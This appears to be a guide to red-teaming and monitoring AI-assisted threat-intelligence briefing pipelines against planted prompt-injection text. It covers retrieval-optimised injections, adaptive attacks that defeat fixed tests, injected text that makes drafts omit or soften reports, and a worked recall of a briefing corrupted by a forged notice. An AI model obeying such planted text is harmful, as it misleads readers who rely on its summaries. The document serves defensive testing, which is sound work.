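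Testers should plant test text only where an outsider could write. Gray Swan followed this rule when it tested a new model on 85 recorded agent sessions, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Each location also had to hold text of any length, which a log field that cuts text off can't do. Gray Swan replayed each session from the point where the agent read the planted text, so the test couldn't show whether the agent would have found that text on its own.

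Suppose the desk publishes 200 test pages:

| Stage | How the desk checks | Items that get this far |
|---|---|---|
| The desk collects the page | Search the store of originals | 160 |
| The search gives it to a model | Search the saved context windows | 80 |
| It changes the draft | Compare with a draft made without it | 20 |
| It passes review | Search the approved version | 4 |
| It reaches a reader | Open a test mailbox and ask an assistant for a summary | 4 |

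The success rate for the whole chain is 2% (4 of 200). A test of the model alone would have given 25% (20 of 80), and the chain without the analysts would have given 10%. The desk depends on its analysts for the reduction from 10% to 2%, and should consider this before giving them less time.

Approved test items go only to the test mailbox, and the mailing software removes them from the real briefing. Two people keep a register of every test item and remove the items from the archive afterwards. Analysts know that tests happen but not when, because reviewers who recognised the test items would catch them all. A state agency would probably need a stricter register, since a forgotten test item in a classified archive could mislead people for years.

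Testing an attack without the search step can make it look stronger or weaker than it is. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Reach the Generator?*, tested attacks that tried to get a product into a shopping assistant's top three recommendations. When the researchers guaranteed that the altered product description would reach the model, direct orders to the model worked 43.5% of the time. When the search had to find the description first, they worked about 15% of the time, partly because the added text made it a poorer match for the shopper's question. The success rate of another attack, which stayed close to the question, rose from 49.5% to 53.5% when the search was included. These figures come from product listings and one small model, so they won't carry over to a threat-intelligence archive.

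If the search never retrieves a test item, that is only weak evidence that the pipeline is safe. Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, found that ordinary planted text never came up for natural questions in 11 standard document collections. Text they had optimised for retrieval came up almost every time, for as little as $0.21 per question. The desk should therefore test each item through the ordinary search and again by placing it directly in the context window. The direct test shows what would happen if the search retrieved a more careful attacker's text.

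### Scoring omissions, softer wording and blocked reports

A draft can contain the marker even when the attack failed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) describes tests that save a full trace of what the agent read, wrote and did. A short answer made up mostly of the marker counts as a full success for the attack, while an answer that quotes or discusses the marker counts as a partial success at most. For a reporting desk, quoting the marker may even be correct, because it is useful for a draft to warn of planted text on a page.

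A draft doesn't show what was left out of it, so the desk needs to test with pairs of items. Both items in a pair report the same invented break-in, but only one contains text meant to keep it out of the briefing. Suppose that in 120 pairs, 84 of the plain versions and 60 of the hostile ones reach the draft. The planted text then reduced the share reaching the draft from 70% to 50%. Without the plain versions, the desk couldn't tell how many of the 60 hostile items left out were dropped in ordinary editing.

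The same pairs can reveal softer wording. Two people, without knowing which version they are reading, record whether each draft recommends action and how certain it sounds on the seven-step scale in the American standards. The log experiment by Pandey and Bhujang showed that a count of explicit false verdicts would miss this kind of change.

The desk should report test results separately for each kind of harm. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, makes this point. Its attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average across five tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. If the desk averaged its own results, good scores on article summaries could similarly hide a serious weakness in the indicator feed.

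Tests also have to measure how much legitimate material the defences block, using a realistic mix of hostile and legitimate documents. Yin and colleagues trained a filter that caught nearly every attack. About 3% of its alarms were false when half the documents were hostile, but about 29% were false when one in ten was hostile. The share of hostile items the desk receives is probably much lower than one in ten, which would make the proportion of false alarms even higher.

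Other safeguards can also block legitimate reports, so the desk should run 100 past reports that proved important through the whole pipeline and count how many reach the draft. If the safeguards stop 3% of 400 legitimate reports a day, the desk loses 12, as many as it puts in a briefing.

### What zero successes in 120 trials means

Suppose the desk runs 120 hostile test items and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that would still produce no successes at least 5% of the time is roughly 3/n, which is the 95% upper bound on the success rate. For 120 trials, this bound is about 2.5%.

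At 2.5%, a desk that receives 40 hostile items a day would have one success a day:

| Trials without a success | 95% upper bound on the true rate | Successes at that rate, with 40 hostile items a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 4 a day |
| 120 | 2.5% | 1 a day |
| 600 | 0.5% | 1 every 5 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 every 25 days |
| 43,800 | 0.007% | 1 a year |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but a clean test of 120 items can't establish that.

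The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the desk wrote 12 texts and ran each one ten times, the model might treat all ten copies alike. The test would then amount to about 12 trials, and the bound would be 25% by the same rule, or 22% if calculated exactly. Varying the wording, subject and input is therefore more useful than repeating the same item.

An analyst who spent two minutes on each of 3,000 drafts would need 100 hours. Software can run the 3,000 items through the pipeline up to the draft stage and compare the results, so analysts only need to review a smaller sample mixed in with their normal work. Comparing two versions of the pipeline also takes many trials. The desk needs about 600 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 5% to 2%, so a small improvement after a model update may only be luck.

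### Why fixed tests overstate safety

Even 43,800 trials would test the pipeline only against the kinds of attack they include. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that a prompt from a fixed set doesn't adapt to the defence, whereas an attacker who sees the response can learn where the defence fails. Outsiders don't usually see what the desk's models write, but some may see the briefing. If one of the 40 recipients forwards it, whoever wrote a planted page can find out whether the page's claim was included.

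CAISI compared existing attacks with newly developed ones on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks on one set of tasks and tried them on tasks they had held back, where the best succeeded 81% of the time. The model is long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the testing method is still sound.

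*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to them. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The researchers assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, which is reasonable for a state but may overstate what a small criminal group would use against one intelligence desk.

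GAO describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker used several AI agents to test malicious code against different security products and refine ways to evade them. The attacker was targeting conventional detection, but the same approach could work against a reporting pipeline if the attacker has a copy of its software.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that in one of Gray Swan's public competitions, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models and beat every model at least once. One success among so many attempts is little evidence of the usual risk, and the models differed sharply in how often they failed. Attacks that beat the strongest models often worked on weaker ones, but attacks that beat weaker models worked on the strongest much less often. The desk can therefore develop its test attacks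 against the most resistant model it can get, then try them on the model it uses.

The desk should keep a fixed set of tests to check whether an update has made the pipeline worse. Every few months, the desk should also give a small team a description of the defences, show it the result of each attack, and let it revise each item up to 25 times. In CAISI's tests, the average attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, even when the same attacks were repeated. The team should reserve half of its scenarios for the final score so that it can't tune its attacks to them.

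Repeated rounds of testing can't make a pipeline completely secure. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true statement, to the guardrails on AI systems. NIST (2026) presented the proof as support for continuous monitoring and updating. The proof limits what any fixed set of guardrails can guarantee, but it doesn't show how easily an attacker could find a gap in a particular pipeline.

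### Watching the pipeline between tests

Between tests, the desk watches for changes that might mean an attack has begun:

| Signal | Possible innocent cause | What the desk checks first |
|---|---|---|
| More refusals than usual | The supplier changed a filter | Whether the refused items share a source |
| A sudden change in verdicts | Someone updated a model or prompt | The change log, then a set of old items with known answers |
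| Text addressed to a model | An article about prompt injection | Whether a human visitor would see the text |
| A claim that rests on one new source | A genuine first report | Whether the claim tells readers they are safe |

Each signal needs a normal level for comparison. If the desk usually gets two refusals a day and they are independent, chance alone would produce seven or more in a day about once every 220 days, so seven is a reasonable alarm threshold. A single refusal still matters to the analyst handling that sample, as the planted requests in malware showed.

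Running the same 50 old items through the pipeline every morning helps the desk find out why verdicts have changed. If the verdicts on these items have changed too, the desk should suspect the model, the instructions or the archive. If they haven't, the day's inputs are the more likely cause.

*AI Data Security* (NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, 2025) offers a rule of thumb for telling attacks from data drift, which is natural change in the data a system receives. Slow change suggests drift, and abrupt change suggests an attacker. This is a reasonable starting point, but a patient insider could change the archive a few words at a time, and a model update can cause an abrupt change without any attacker. A single planted claim may not affect the statistics, so the list includes claims that rest on one new source.

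### Correcting one corrupted item

On Thursday, a hospital's security chief calls the desk to report that intruders have just used a new attack on the hospital's backup program. The hospital runs version 8, which Monday's briefing, number 212, said was safe from that attack. The briefing's claim came from a forged notice on a web page. An analyst approved the claim because an article agreed with it, without noticing that the article had copied the notice.

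The analyst on duty stops scheduled mailings and new entries in the indicator feed. Existing entries stay in place, because removing all of them would also lift the genuine blocks. Without waiting to find the cause, the desk tells all 40 recipients not to rely on the claim about version 8. Staff can still send other urgent briefings if they prepare and check them by hand. GAO includes this kind of fallback to manual procedures or rule-based tools among its policy options.

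Next, before anyone deletes the notice, the desk saves the complete context window, including the instructions and the order of the passages, along with the model's version, its settings and every draft. It also saves the original web page and a copy of the search index, since the attacker may change the page and the desk is about to change the index.

An investigator then runs the saved session 20 times with the forged notice and the copied article, and 20 times without them. If the claim that version 8 is safe appears in 17 of the drafts produced with the two documents and in none of the others, the documents almost certainly caused the error. If the drafts are wrong with or without the documents, the desk has to check the model, the instructions and the other passages. The comparison can't show whether a false statement or a hidden instruction caused the error, so someone also has to read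 both documents.

The desk now follows the notice forward through its records:

| What the desk looks for | What it finds |
|---|---|
| Stored copies and text made from them | The notice, the second article and three completed forms |
| Model sessions that read any of these | 31 |
| Draft items from those sessions | 9 |
| Released claims that relied on them | 4, in briefings 209, 212 and 214 |
| Entries in the indicator feed | 1 |
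| Recipients | 40, two of which republish the briefing for their own members |

The drafting model took the claim in briefing 214 from briefing 212, which it had found in the archive and used as background, so a search for the notice alone would have missed the claim. The desk repeats the search for each affected briefing until it finds nothing new. Analysts also check what the nine drafts left out, because the false notice may have led a model to drop a report that version 8 was vulnerable.

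To correct the document store, the desk moves the notice and the copied article out of the searchable archive and keeps them as evidence. It removes the passages made from them from the search index and attaches a correction to each affected briefing. It then asks about version 8 in several ways to confirm that the pipeline no longer gives the false answer.

The desk begins the reissued item by stating that version 8 is vulnerable and the earlier advice was wrong. It tells readers to check their logs from Monday onwards, because anyone who trusted the original item may have delayed a fix. The desk signs the reissued item and revokes the false indicator. It asks all 40 recipients to confirm that they have read the correction, and an analyst telephones anyone who has not replied by evening.

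The desk also notifies the two organisations that republished the briefing, the company whose notice the attacker forged, and any partner that collects the same web pages. It gives them the page's address and fingerprint, but withholds anything that would identify the hospital unless the hospital agrees to share it.

The desk resumes scheduled release only after it has fixed the weakness and tested the fix. In this case, the weakness was that the software did not show the analyst that both articles had one origin, as it should have. The desk adds the forged notice and several reworded versions of it to its test cases. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) similarly calls for verifying containment before an agent resumes work, and it also recommends drills. A drill would quickly show the desk whether its records are good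 enough to trace one article to 31 sessions.

State agencies can recall reports too. The CIA retracted or revised 19 products in February 2026, although the stated grounds were analytic standards, not AI tampering. An internal review led by the deputy director had agreed with an outside board's findings. The agency published redacted versions of three of the products, including one from January 2015. The case shows that an agency can withdraw finished intelligence after 11 years, but the announcement doesn't explain how the CIA reached the original readers or traced later reports that relied on those products. An agency that found a planted falsehood in a report would need to do both much sooner.

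### Official guidance on testing and data security

The May 2025 guidance from NSA, CISA, FBI and partners, including agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, has the most detail on records. It recommends a signed, append-only log of where data came from and how it changed, so that nobody can alter the history unnoticed. It also calls for fresh verification whenever new data or user feedback enters a model. A desk could apply the same rule to its archive, although much of the guidance concerns training data.

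The guidance also recommends recording each file's fingerprint and checking it at every download. This matters for a desk that saves links, because anyone can buy an expired domain and replace the page. The agencies note that buying enough expired domains to poison one image collection could cost as little as $60.

Its advice on web data fits a reporting desk less well. The agencies suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, since an attacker would then have to poison many of them. The desk's own rule of counting independent origins is safer.

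NIST's work is spread over several projects. CAISI's advice on adaptive, repeated and task-by-task testing is the most directly useful, but its published experiments measure harmful actions by agents and don't cover slanted summaries. In a Federal Register notice (2026), CAISI asked for evidence on how to secure agents, to inform its testing methods and guidelines. By May, NIST staff were preparing sets of security measures for agentic, generative and predictive AI, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026). In November NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), which defines common terms for attacks and defences. Comments on the draft are due by December 18.

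The October practices from NIST, NSA and CISA cover incident handling from preparation to public reporting. They are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to. Actions caused by prompt injection count as instructed, so a briefing corrupted by planted text falls outside the definition. Teams handling a corrupted briefing can still adapt the steps for keeping evidence and notifying affected parties.

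GAO's November assessment is the most relevant to the desk's daily work. It lists options that policymakers may adopt, including validating the output of AI security tools before and during deployment, requiring human authorisation for consequential actions, and expanding test environments. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in cyber attack or defence.

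A buyer can't rely on a vendor's statement that its briefing product has passed security testing. The buyer should ask how many different attacks the vendor tried, whether the testers could revise them after seeing the results, and whether they counted omissions. If the vendor ran 120 fixed prompts and none succeeded, the buyer should run its own tests before letting the product email anyone.
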